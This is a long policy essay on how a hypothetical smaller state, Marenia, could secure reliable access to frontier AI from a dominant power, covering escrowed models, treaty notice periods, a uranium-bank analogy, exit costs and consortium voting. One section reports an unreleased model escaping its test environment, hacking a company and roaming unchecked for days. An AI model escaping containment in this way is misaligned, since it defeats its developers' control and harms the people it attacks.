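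Reiners is persuasive about what Washington wanted in June and what it is likely to do next. The republican reply is stronger on whether other states are free, because predicting American behavior gives them no control over it. Reiners also wants the United States to guarantee access, so the two sides can agree on that remedy, but they would disagree about what kind of guarantee is good enough.

### Seven kinds of guarantee

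The table ranks seven guarantees for Marenia from weakest to strongest, supposing that the superior power has turned hostile.

| Guarantee | What would stop a cut-off | Who can set it in motion | How fast it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Embarrassment | Any government | Slowly, if at all | The superior power can take it back |
| Contract | A claim for damages | Marenia | Months or years | A government order overrides it |
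| Joint ownership | Votes on the company's board | Marenia and the other owners | Weeks | A government order overrides it |
| Treaty | A ruling, then penalties | Marenia and its allies | Months | Security exceptions |
| Notice period with fixed grounds | A duty to keep the service running while Marenia replaces it | Marenia, through a fast panel | Days | The superior power still holds the switch |
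| Model in escrow | A copy beyond the superior power's reach | A custodian, at Marenia's request | Days | The copy may be out of date |
| Model on Marenia's hardware | The superior power has nothing to switch off | Nobody needs to act | At once | No updates, and chips wear out |

A contract can require the supplier to refund Marenia, but the refund would be small. At $180 million a year, eighteen days of service cost about $8.9 million, while replacing the hospitals' model would cost $400 million. A more useful clause would require the supplier to switch Marenia automatically to an older model if Marenia lost access to the newest one. That would have worked in June, when the order covered only two models.

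A state that owns part of an AI company can still lose access to its systems, because export controls apply to the company whoever owns its shares. Joint ownership did not protect Iran's access to enriched uranium. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10 percent in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France. After the 1979 revolution France refused to deliver enriched uranium, and Iran never received any, although it kept its stake.

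The current US program for exporting American AI leaves little room for shared control. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) explains that the models in its export packages must in principle come from companies that Americans own and control. A foreign "national champion" such as France's Mistral could supply the model instead, but only in its home country and with the Commerce Department's approval. Joint ownership would protect Marenia only if each owner kept a working copy of the model at home.

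A treaty could oblige the superior power to issue the licenses Marenia needs. But trade treaties usually contain security exceptions, some of them very broad. The WTO's main agreement on trade in goods lets a member take certain actions that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. If an AI treaty copied that wording without limiting it, a letter like Lutnick's might comply with the treaty.

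The treaty should therefore fix the grounds for withdrawal in advance. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that could supply one such ground. The scale asks:

- how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to use
- how easily others could find it

A treaty might allow immediate withdrawal only if independent testers confirmed that a flaw gave attackers an ability they couldn't get from any model already on the market. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would not have met this standard, and Fable 5 would have stayed available while engineers fixed the flaw. To withdraw access for any other reason, the superior power would have to give fourteen months' notice for the hospitals and two years' notice for cyber defense.

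American practice has moved the other way. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework for its reviews. Without seeing the criteria, a foreign ministry cannot challenge a decision for departing from them.

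Even with good rules, a hostile superior power could ignore the notice period and switch the model off in minutes. Marenia can prevent this only by having a copy of the model's parameters on hardware it controls, and it would need the superior power's permission to get that copy. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both treat transferring a model's parameters as a much clearer case of export than allowing remote use. Marenia would also need chips, and the November rule shows that a government can impose a new license requirement on those within three days. Marenia should therefore have both the parameters and the chips delivered before its hospitals come to rely on the model.

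After delivery, the superior power would have little left to withdraw. Suppose the hospitals need 400 chips, Marenia installs 500, and 8 percent of the working chips fail each year. The system would have enough chips for about two years and eight months, more than twice the time needed to replace the model. Marenia should also disconnect the system from the internet for a month to test whether the supplier's software keeps working without regular online permission.

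Few companies will want to hand over their most valuable asset, so under an escrow arrangement the supplier would deposit an encrypted copy with a custodian outside the superior power's territory. The custodian would release it if Marenia's service stopped for more than 24 hours without a permitted reason. One custodian might give in to pressure from the superior power, so the supplier could divide the key among five, any three of whom could unlock the copy. If each had a 10 percent chance of giving in, independently of the others, the chance of three or more giving in and blocking the release would be about 0.9 percent. However, a hostile superior power would presumably put pressure on all five, so they should not all depend on it for the same things.

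If Marenia kept suitable hardware ready and rehearsed the release, it might have an escrow copy running within five days. Only the cyber defense center would need one sooner.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

Countries with nuclear power stations have a similar problem, because most of them buy enriched uranium from a few suppliers who could refuse to sell it for political reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, therefore owns an emergency stock in Kazakhstan. An American nonprofit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, started the project in 2006 by offering $50 million if others gave $100 million (Arms Control Association). The United States, the EU, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates provided the rest.

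The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Jawerth writes in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that this is typically enough to fill the core of one large reactor or to refuel it three times. The world had about 440 power reactors in 2021, so the bank could help a country whose suppliers had cut it off, but not many countries at once.

A country can buy from the bank only if it meets five conditions, which the IAEA sets out:

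- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to one of its power stations.
- It cannot get uranium from the market, another state or anywhere else.
- The agency's latest report found that it had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The agency's Board of Governors is not considering any issue about its compliance with inspections.
- It has a comprehensive inspection agreement that will cover the uranium.

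The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The buyer may use the uranium only to make reactor fuel and needs the agency's consent to enrich it further or transfer it.

The agency's director general checks the request against criteria that the board approved in advance, so the supplier that cut the country off doesn't decide whether it gets help. This is the most useful feature for AI. An AI escrow could work the same way, with inspections to confirm that Marenia used the model only for its hospitals.

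The fourth condition is a weakness because a state can fail it while the board is still considering an issue, before the board has found a violation. The United States, Russia and China all sit on the board. If an AI bank copied this condition, a superior power might be able to block a release to Marenia by raising a complaint against it just before cutting off its access. A better rule would disqualify Marenia only after an independent finding against it.

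Location matters too. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency needed transit agreements with Russia and China to move uranium to and from the site. The first delivery took more than four weeks. A custodian could send a model's parameters over a cable in hours, but the cable should not pass through the superior power's territory.

An AI bank would need less stock than the uranium bank, which has to replace every tonne it sells, because one deposited model can serve any number of countries. But the supplier would have to deposit each new version, since a frontier model may fall behind within months, while uranium stays useful for decades. The AI bank would also need much better security, because a thief can copy a model without anything going missing, whereas inspectors can weigh and trace uranium.

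### When a model has to be recalled

A guarantee of access that nobody could override would be dangerous. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked a technology company. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress responded with a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. If Marenia ran such a model on its own hardware, the developer could not stop the model.

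This is a good reason for someone to be able to withdraw a model, but not for the superior power to decide alone which countries lose it. A model that might escape or help criminals is about as dangerous in the superior power's own hospitals as in Marenia's, so the treaty could require any withdrawal made for safety reasons to cover domestic users too. The European Commission asked for something close to this in June, when it said measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)).

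Such a rule would also make Reiners's point about cost more reliable. If the superior power could cut off Marenia only by cutting off its own citizens, a false safety claim would hurt the superior power too, even if the company could check nationality well. The June 26 list, which restored Mythos 5 to American organizations first, would have broken the rule. The superior power could still evade it by giving its own agencies a slightly different model under another name, so the rule should cover all models that share the flaw.

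Hospitals could still have a model to use after a safety withdrawal. When Fable 5's new filter blocks a request, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model. A treaty could likewise require a safe earlier version to take over whenever the superior power recalled the current one. For models on Marenia's own hardware, Marenia could hold the off switch but agree to use it within an hour if a joint safety panel told it to. If Marenia refused, it would lose its updates and its right to the escrow copy.

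These rules work better for some services than for others. A model that sorts patients doesn't need the ability to break into computers, so the supplier could hand over a version without it. The cyber defense center does need a model that finds vulnerabilities, and attackers could use a stolen copy to find them too. The center also has the strongest need for a model on its own hardware, but the superior power would have good reasons to refuse to provide one. Marenia may have to accept a less capable model as the center's standby.

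### Secure access and dependence

Another objection is that a guarantee would make Marenia more dependent. GPPi warns that Europe could secure access to the best American technology only by becoming more dependent and more vulnerable to coercion. Once Marenia's hospitals trusted the guarantee, they might dismiss the staff who could run them without the model. Replacing the model could then take thirty months instead of fourteen, so a fourteen-month notice period would no longer be enough.

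The uranium bank could also remove a country's reason to build its own fuel plants without removing its right to build them. The IAEA says the bank doesn't affect that right, but Sam Nunn, the co-chairman of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised it for giving countries an alternative to enriching uranium themselves.

Refusing foreign models also has drawbacks. The EU is considering a law that would steer sensitive public-sector work away from cloud and AI providers with ties to non-EU countries. ICLE objects that this could deprive Europe of the best American AI in the areas where it matters most. Marenia's government needs a good reason to turn down a foreign model that would give the country's patients better care.

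A guarantee is worth the added dependence only if it is reliable enough. Suppose Marenia has a 10 percent chance each year of a permanent cut-off without a guarantee and a 2 percent chance with one. Replacing the model in all three services now costs $1.22 billion, so the expected loss without a guarantee is $122 million a year. With a guarantee, the expected loss would be smaller unless the replacement cost rose above $6.1 billion, five times today's figure.

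But a hostile superior power could choose when to break the guarantee, and could wait until Marenia was fully dependent. A guarantee that is only a promise could then leave Marenia worse off than having none, because it encourages dependence without preventing the power from cutting off access. The objection is much weaker if the model runs on Marenia's own hardware, since Marenia would need skilled staff to run it and could keep using it if relations broke down.

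A guarantee can also require Marenia to keep some ability to replace the model. An article in Lawfare recommends that Europe maintain "AI latency", meaning the people, computing resources and institutions it would need to produce a good enough substitute quickly if it lost access. The treaty could require Marenia to rehearse such a switch every year, and set the notice period to the time the rehearsal suggests a full replacement would take. If that estimate rose from fourteen months to eighteen, the superior power would owe eighteen months' notice. The superior power would have a reason to help Marenia stay able to leave, because it would owe longer notice as Marenia became more dependent.

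## Whether an affected state can afford to leave

If Marenia could replace its supplier within a week at little cost, the supplier's threat to cut off its hospitals would hardly matter, and Marenia would depend much less on treaties and tribunals for protection. A country that can't afford to leave has to rely on them completely, so the same contract can be harmless to one state and dangerous to another.

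### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization treats them badly: they leave (exit), or they stay and complain (voice). Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who would complain most effectively are often the first to go. When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, and the parents who remain have less influence. But complaints work better when the people making them can credibly threaten to leave.

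Republican theorists have mostly concentrated on voice, and Taylor thinks in *Exit Left* (2017) that they have neglected exit. In Pettit's example of the alcohol cupboard, a friend keeps the key and follows the owner's instructions. Taylor instead imagines many people competing to keep the key, at different prices and levels of quality. The owner would hardly need to give instructions, because she could drop a bad keyholder, and every keyholder would know it.

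According to Taylor, exit restrains a powerful party only if leaving is legal, affordable, and costly to that party. Marenia may legally end its contracts, but leaving would be expensive and would cost the supplier only 0.3 percent of its revenue. If forty such countries left together, the supplier would lose 12 percent of its revenue, which is one more reason for weaker states to bargain jointly.

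The pattern Hirschman described in schools could also occur among states. France has its own AI developer, Mistral, so it could probably give up American models sooner than Marenia could. If the richest customers left first, the others would lose their most influential allies. Taylor expects cheaper exit to hurt the most vulnerable at first, because only the well-off can afford it, and to help them once everyone can. He proposes helping the vulnerable pay for exit. For states, this could mean a shared standby data center that rich states mostly fund and poor states can use on the same terms.

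Critics object that the threat of exit puts pressure on a supplier but doesn't give anyone control over it. A company that fears losing customers will try to please them, but it decides how, and it will try hardest with those most likely to leave. If Marenia leaves because someone tampered with its tax office's model, it may never learn who ordered the change, and it can't stop the supplier from doing the same to another country. The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh similarly argues that employees need a way to object while they stay in a job, because leaving is expensive and risky.

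Taylor replies that customers' choices reveal their interests, and that competition forces suppliers to track those interests even if nobody has a vote. He also distrusts the alternative of having officials protect the weak directly, because they would need discretion, which he expects them to abuse. An alliance that holds Marenia's deposits would have this kind of discretion.

The objection seems right about customers who stay, but it is weaker against those who can leave. Once Marenia leaves a supplier, the supplier can no longer interfere with the service, so it has no power that Marenia needs to control. This defense of exit works only where leaving ends the supplier's power.

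### Leaving a service and leaving a power's reach

If Marenia ends all three contracts, the company can no longer shut down the hospitals' model, raise its price or alter the version that the tax office uses. The superior power's agencies can still break into Marenian networks, since they never needed a contract for that. Its government can still impose sanctions and refuse chip licenses, and its armed forces are as strong as before.

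Taylor concedes that few people outside a global elite can easily escape an abusive national government. Someone who emigrates at least comes under different laws, but a state can't move, and a cyberattack can reach any territory.

Leaving may even make a state more vulnerable. Marenia's cyber defense center would give up the best available model for finding intruders, while the superior power's agencies would keep theirs. The superior power could also punish Marenia with sanctions, which would make leaving expensive even if Marenia were legally free to do it.

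An assessor should therefore record whether leaving would end each means of interference in the inventory. Leaving would end cut-offs, surcharges and model tampering, because they all depend on the contract. Intrusions, sanctions and military threats could continue after the state leaves, so a low exit cost should not count as protection against them.

### What leaving would cost Marenia

A simple formula gives the cost of leaving a service:

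*exit cost = monthly loss × months to switch + lasting cost of weaker models*

The monthly loss covers extra staff, late treatment, uncollected tax, damage from intrusions and the work of installing a replacement, minus the fees Marenia stops paying. The months to switch end when the replacement reaches its best performance. The lasting cost is the loss caused by the replacement's weaknesses after that, counted here over five years.

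The table applies the formula to Marenia, using hypothetical figures in millions of dollars. In the second column, Marenia has no fallback, and the results match the replacement costs in its inventory. In the third column, it keeps an open-weight model on its own hardware and has practiced switching to it.

| Service | Without a fallback | With a tested fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 25 × 14 + 50 = 400 | 10 × 2 + 50 = 70 |
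| Tax office | 12 × 9 + 12 = 120 | 5 × 1 + 12 = 17 |
| Cyber defense | 25 × 24 + 100 = 700 | 15 × 4 + 100 = 160 |
| Total | 1,220 | 247 |

The fallback cuts the exit cost by about 80 percent, to less than a year and a half of fees. It also limits what a hostile power can extract. If the superior power demanded a concession costing Marenia $300 million, giving in would be cheaper than leaving without the fallback, but more expensive than leaving with it.

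Suppose the fallback costs $40 million a year to maintain. It saves $973 million if a permanent cut-off happens, so on average it pays for itself if the chance of one is above about 4 percent a year. A large part of the fallback's purpose, which this calculation leaves out, is to spare Marenia the concessions it would make to avoid a cut-off. A finance ministry that trusted the supplier might overlook this benefit, put the chance of a cut-off at 2 percent, and call the fallback a waste of money.

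If an untested fallback had a 50 percent chance of failing when needed, the expected exit cost would be about $730 million, three times the expected cost with a tested fallback.

Once Marenia has a tested fallback, about two-thirds of what it would still lose by leaving comes from the replacement's weaker performance. Marenia's freedom to leave then depends mostly on how good the alternatives are.

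### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the most practical fallback. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines several tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

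Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI put the average at four months in early 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a gap of six to seven months in cyber capability, which matters most to Marenia's defense center.

Hospitals could easily accept a replacement that sorted patients as well as the best closed model did three months earlier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do much of the coding and agent work that customers pay Anthropic for. They contrast these models with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025 but which they say nobody used for economically valuable work.

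In cyber defense, a model that is only a few months behind can be much less capable. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure at release, but it succeeded far less often than the strongest closed models in the July intrusion tests. A defender using the weaker model could miss flaws that an attacker using the stronger one would find. Raschka also notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so a government with access to unreleased models could be further ahead than any public comparison shows.

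These figures suggest that Marenia could soon afford to leave its hospital supplier, and the tax office is probably in a similar position. The cyber defense center is not, and better open-weight models alone won't change that while attackers can use stronger models.

### National and European compute projects

Many governments are paying for their own data centers and models, which they often call "sovereign AI". *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes several of these projects. India's government has committed about $1.14 billion to computing infrastructure and to models for the country's many languages. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed company, HUMAIN, to build Arabic models. The United Arab Emirates is working with Microsoft and a local company, Core42, and aims to have the first fully "AI-native" government by 2027.

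None of this money is enough to compete at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the cost of a single Chinese data center at $6.4 billion. India's whole program costs less than a fifth of that, and the data center is small by American standards. Europe is also well behind. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data center capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, but most such chips are American designs, and Washington can require licenses for them.

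A state also does not necessarily control a project on its own soil. The EU, for instance, relies on American cloud providers. Singh and Sengupta add that a sovereign model can gradually stop being sovereign as foreign updates and connected services change how it behaves. For the Emirati project, the question is whether government services would keep running if Washington changed its mind and ordered Microsoft to stop supporting them.

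Singh and Sengupta's planning model can help a country decide where to spend. In the model, a country's control over its AI models depends partly on its data capacity multiplied by its computing capacity, each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose Marenia scores 0.8 on data and 0.2 on computing, for a product of 0.16. Raising data to 1 would increase the product only to 0.20, while raising computing to 0.6 would triple it to 0.48. Marenia would therefore gain little from another language database until it had more computing capacity to run models on.

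Singh and Sengupta conclude that states should manage their dependence instead of trying to end it. That is sensible advice about training models, but a state can aim for much more independence in running them. Marenia's hospitals need about 400 chips, not 100,000. A government that spent its whole budget on a national model and left its hospitals without a standby would gain prestige but find it no easier to leave.

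### China's compute shortage

The best open-weight models come from China, which is short of advanced chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. The site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will have 141,000 in early 2028.

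Chips are a bigger problem for China than electricity. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers there, though they warn that published estimates differ by a factor of fifteen. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

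The shortage hardly affects a Chinese model that Marenia has already downloaded, because the model runs on Marenian hardware. But it limits how many countries could rent AI from China if they all left American suppliers at once, and it could slow the development of new models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Marenia should plan for a gap near the top of that range, even though Chinese developers have so far done remarkably well with few chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

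### Whether switching only changes masters

Reiners thinks Europeans may find cheap Chinese open-weight models irresistible, at a time when the EU has come to share American worries about the security of Chinese technology. Whether a state gains anything by leaving one superior power for the other depends on whether it rents the new model or holds a copy.

China's own export controls show the difference. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models that contain restricted technology overseas, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Some of the controls are outright bans, which cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies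 in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The American order of June 2026 cut off people who used models remotely. The Chinese draft would leave remote users alone and control the transfer of the technology itself. Marenia could still rent a Chinese model under the draft, but Beijing could later restrict remote access too. By July, Chinese officials had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Running a copy on its own machines would free Marenia from this dependence, but the draft would control the transfer of such a copy.

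The exemptions help because technology that is already public through open-source releases would fall outside the controls, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, less than a week after the proposal, an account affiliated with Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. Beijing evidently wants its models to spread, but new open-source exports would still need a license, which the government could refuse.

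Nobody can take back a model that Marenia has downloaded, but China can withhold its successors. If it did, a model three months behind the frontier would be fifteen months behind a year later, assuming the frontier kept moving at the same pace. The hospitals could use it for years, but the cyber defense center would soon struggle with it. The model might also contain a hidden flaw, which Marenia would have to look for without the developer's help.

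So renting from China would leave Marenia dominated by China instead, while running a downloaded Chinese model would largely free the hospitals and the tax office from both powers for as long as their hardware lasted. Marenia would be safer still with open-weight models from several countries. Taylor quotes Adam Smith's remark that a tradesman who serves a hundred or a thousand customers is "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them". A state that can choose among Kimi, Ergo and a European model is in a somewhat similar position, although it has only three suppliers and two of them are subject to superior AI powers.

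Chip supply is harder to diversify. A state that runs a Chinese model on American chips depends on the United States for spare parts and on China for new versions of the model. Either government could make the system degrade over time by withholding them, but neither could switch it off.

### What the superior power must leave alone

A right to leave requires the superior power to refrain from three things: penalties for leaving, lock-in, and pressure on rival suppliers.

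A supplier can easily disguise a penalty for leaving as a discount. Suppose it takes $20 million a year off Marenia's bill in return for a ten-year contract. If Marenia only loses future discounts when it leaves, it has lost a reward, but if it must also repay past discounts, it is paying a penalty. Leaving after four years would then cost an extra $80 million, raising Marenia's exit cost, even with a fallback, from $247 million to $327 million. A government can also penalize countries that have left, for example by delaying their security warnings or chip licenses. A treaty should ban both these repayment terms and government penalties for leaving.

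Lock-in means arranging a service so that customers can't take what they need when they leave. Marenia's hospitals, for example, may have spent years adjusting the model to their own records and procedures. The supplier should have to hand over those adjustments, the logs and the test results in a form that other models can use, and keep the service running at the old price during the switch. It should not have to hand over the model itself, because requiring that would make the right to leave much harder to negotiate.

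A superior power can keep a state from leaving, even when the contract allows it, by obstructing its own rivals. It might warn a chipmaker in a third country that the company will lose its licenses if it supplies Marenia's standby system, or press websites to stop hosting a competitor's open-weight model. The superior power can still argue against a state's plans to become less dependent. Reiners describes how Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the US State Department, dismissed Europe's plans for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive. Helberg is free to try to persuade Europeans, but refusing them chips because they were not persuaded would be interference.

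The superior power has good reason to worry that chips for a fallback could end up in a dangerous project. A small fixed allowance of chips would largely address this worry. Marenia's 500 chips would need about sixteen years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A treaty could exempt such an allowance from licensing and let inspectors count the chips.

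### Signs that nobody can really leave

The wording of a contract does not reliably show whether a state can leave. Marenia may be entitled to leave on ninety days' notice, but its hospitals would be left without a service if switching took fourteen months and the supplier stopped on day ninety-one.

Prices are better evidence of whether a state can leave than a long record without departures. If a country without a working fallback pays $180 million a year and a similar country with one pays $130 million for the same service, the supplier is probably charging the first country more because it can't leave. A long record without departures is ambiguous because the customers may simply be satisfied. They are more likely to be trapped if they complain every year and renew anyway, or if the one country that did leave lost its chip licenses six months later.

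An assessor should also recalculate the exit cost every year. If it has risen from $247 million to $600 million under the same contract, Marenia has been losing its ability to leave. This can happen without anyone in the superior power intending it, for example if experienced staff retire or more services start using the model.

The best test of whether a state can leave is to leave for a while. Marenia could run ten of its sixty hospitals on the fallback for a week each year, without warning the supplier. It might find that the standby machines have been put to other uses, that their software can't start without the supplier's online approval, or that no one on the night shift knows the procedure. If ministers refuse to hold the test because they fear how the supplier's government would react, their refusal shows that Marenia is not free to leave.

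## Judging whole arrangements

Strength on one condition can sometimes make up for weakness on another, so an assessor has to judge the conditions together. Suppose the superior power offers Marenia free help under published principles, a treaty for trusted partners, or membership of a consortium that builds the models. Marenia has no fallback yet, so leaving its present supplier would cost $1.22 billion. The assessor can compare the offers by asking the change-of-will question about each of the five conditions.

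### A generous leader

The superior power publishes a promise never to use AI to coerce another country. It lets Marenia use its best models for free, which saves Marenia $180 million a year, and it shares new medicines and warnings about software flaws. It has behaved this way for ten years but has not signed any agreement.

| Condition | What would stop interference? | Who can set it in motion? | How fast? | Cost to Marenia |
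|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable limits | Embarrassment | Any government | Complaints within hours, effect uncertain | Goodwill |
| Rights of challenge | Nothing | Nobody | – | – |
| Transparency | Nothing | Nobody | – | – |
| Secure access | Nothing | Nobody | – | – |
| Affordable exit | Leaving, but only for powers that depend on the service | Marenia | 9 to 24 months | $1.22 billion |

This arrangement fails because, if the superior power turned hostile, Marenia could only complain or leave, and leaving would become harder every year. A finance minister can hardly justify spending $40 million a year on a fallback when the original model is free, and ministries will keep finding new uses for that model. If nine services came to depend on it instead of three, at the same average replacement cost, leaving would cost about $3.7 billion. Pettit similarly recommends that states give aid jointly,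 because a single benefactor may make the people it helps dependent on its goodwill.

Marenia might still be right to accept. Its patients would get better care, and a poorer country might have no other way to provide it. The superior power could also make Marenia much freer by giving it copies of the hospital and tax models to run on Marenian hardware, because the power could not switch those copies off later.

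### A treaty for trusted partners

Under the treaty, Marenia pays the normal price and the superior power promises fourteen months' notice before it withdraws a service. The power may skip the notice if it considers its essential security at stake. It must begin talks within thirty days of a complaint and publish a yearly report on suspensions.

| Condition | What would stop interference? | Who can set it in motion? | How fast? | Cost to Marenia |
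|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable limits | A legal duty with no agreed penalty | Marenia can protest | Months | Perhaps its partner status |
| Rights of challenge | Talks, while the decision stays in force | Marenia | 30 days to begin | Diplomats' time |
| Transparency | Nothing directly, but the report supplies evidence | The superior power, which writes it | Up to a year | None |
| Secure access | The notice period, except in security cases | Nobody outside the superior power | At once, if it complies | None |
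| Affordable exit | Leaving, but only for powers that depend on the service | Marenia | 9 to 24 months | $1.22 billion |

Suppose a new government in the superior power wants Marenia to drop its tax on foreign AI companies. On January 1 it cuts off all three services and cites security. The cyber defense center can cope until that evening and the hospitals until January 11. Talks begin on January 31. The tax office reaches its limit in early March. The next annual report lists three suspensions "for security reasons", and the hospitals' replacement is ready two months after the report. The treaty adds only the talks and the report to this sequence of events.

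So the treaty fails too, though it is better than the generous leader's promise, because a government that changed its export policy without any hostility to Marenia would probably give the notice, and fourteen months is long enough to replace the hospital and tax models. Marenia could secure those services with two amendments. One would have an independent panel decide within five days whether the security exception applied, and the other would have a custodian abroad release a copy of the model if the superior power ignored the panel.

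What Marenia gives in return also matters. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues against Europe offering permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks for data centers in exchange for access to American frontier models. Caffarra expects integration with the American labs to lead to further capture. Capture is a fair description of this treaty if Marenia gives twenty years of cheap electricity for access that the superior power can end in a day.

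### Votes and vetoes in real proposals

In a consortium, several governments own and run an AI project together. Most proposed consortia would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, which required some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them.

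The allies had accepted these terms on condition that everyone would renegotiate later. New agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent and began to transfer management away from an American company. This is an encouraging precedent, but the United States had expected its technical lead to shrink, and it accepted less influence later in exchange for early control. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose AI lead was growing might refuse such a deal. It also leaves open whether members could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

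Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) later set out a more detailed plan. The United States would get 52 percent of the votes, and eight other founding members would share 15 percent. Countries "in good standing" would share 10 percent of the equity, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, though companies could not vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (its trained parameters), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

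Nobody can vote the 23 percent until other countries buy it, or at all if companies buy all of it. If the rules left those shares out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. The only remaining check would be the founders' separate approval, which the draft treaty attached to the plan does not require.

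The draft also counts enforcement as a major decision. The other members have at most 48 percent of the votes, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. Forethought presents this kind of control as a reason for the United States to join, since "the US still controls the vast majority of what happens".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), proposes a company instead of an intergovernmental body. People and governments everywhere could buy shares in the AGI developer, with a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. Some shares might carry one vote and others a thousand. On those illustrative figures, if founders held 1 percent of the shares, all with a thousand votes each, and everyone else held one-vote shares, a Marenian pension fund with 2 percent of the shares would have less than 0.2 percent of the votes.

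The company's home government could still forbid it to sell a product. In the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom calls this arrangement a dual veto, because a step needs the support of both the company and that government. Foreign shareholders have no veto. Marenia would share in the profits, but an order like the one of June 2026 could still cut off its hospitals.

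Voting rules that better protect weaker states may drive the strongest one away. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, requires different blocs of members to approve important decisions separately. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the Authority did not weight votes by size and failed to get the United States to join.

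### A consortium that shares the controls

Suppose Marenia joins a consortium that divides votes as Forethought's plan does, with the superior power in the role the plan gives the United States. Its terms go further than the plan's in three ways. Each member runs the models for its public services on its own hardware. Taking a model away from a member requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any three members can suspend a decision for sixty days, except a six-hour emergency measure.

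| Condition | What would stop interference? | Who can set it in motion? | How fast? | Cost to Marenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable limits | A shutdown of the project's data centers | Six of the nine founders | Hours, once they agree | Small, since its services run at home |
| Rights of challenge | The decision waits | Marenia and two other members | At once | Favors owed to both |
| Transparency | Nothing directly, but joint inspectors supply evidence | Any member | Days | A share of the inspectors' budget |
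| Secure access | A working copy in Marenia | Nobody needs to act | At once | Hardware and staff |
| Affordable exit | Leaving with the copy, but only for powers that depend on the service | Marenia | 1 to 4 months | About $250 million, more as the copy ages |

The hospitals and the tax office pass because Marenia would have time to find a replacement if a hostile government in the superior power withheld updates.

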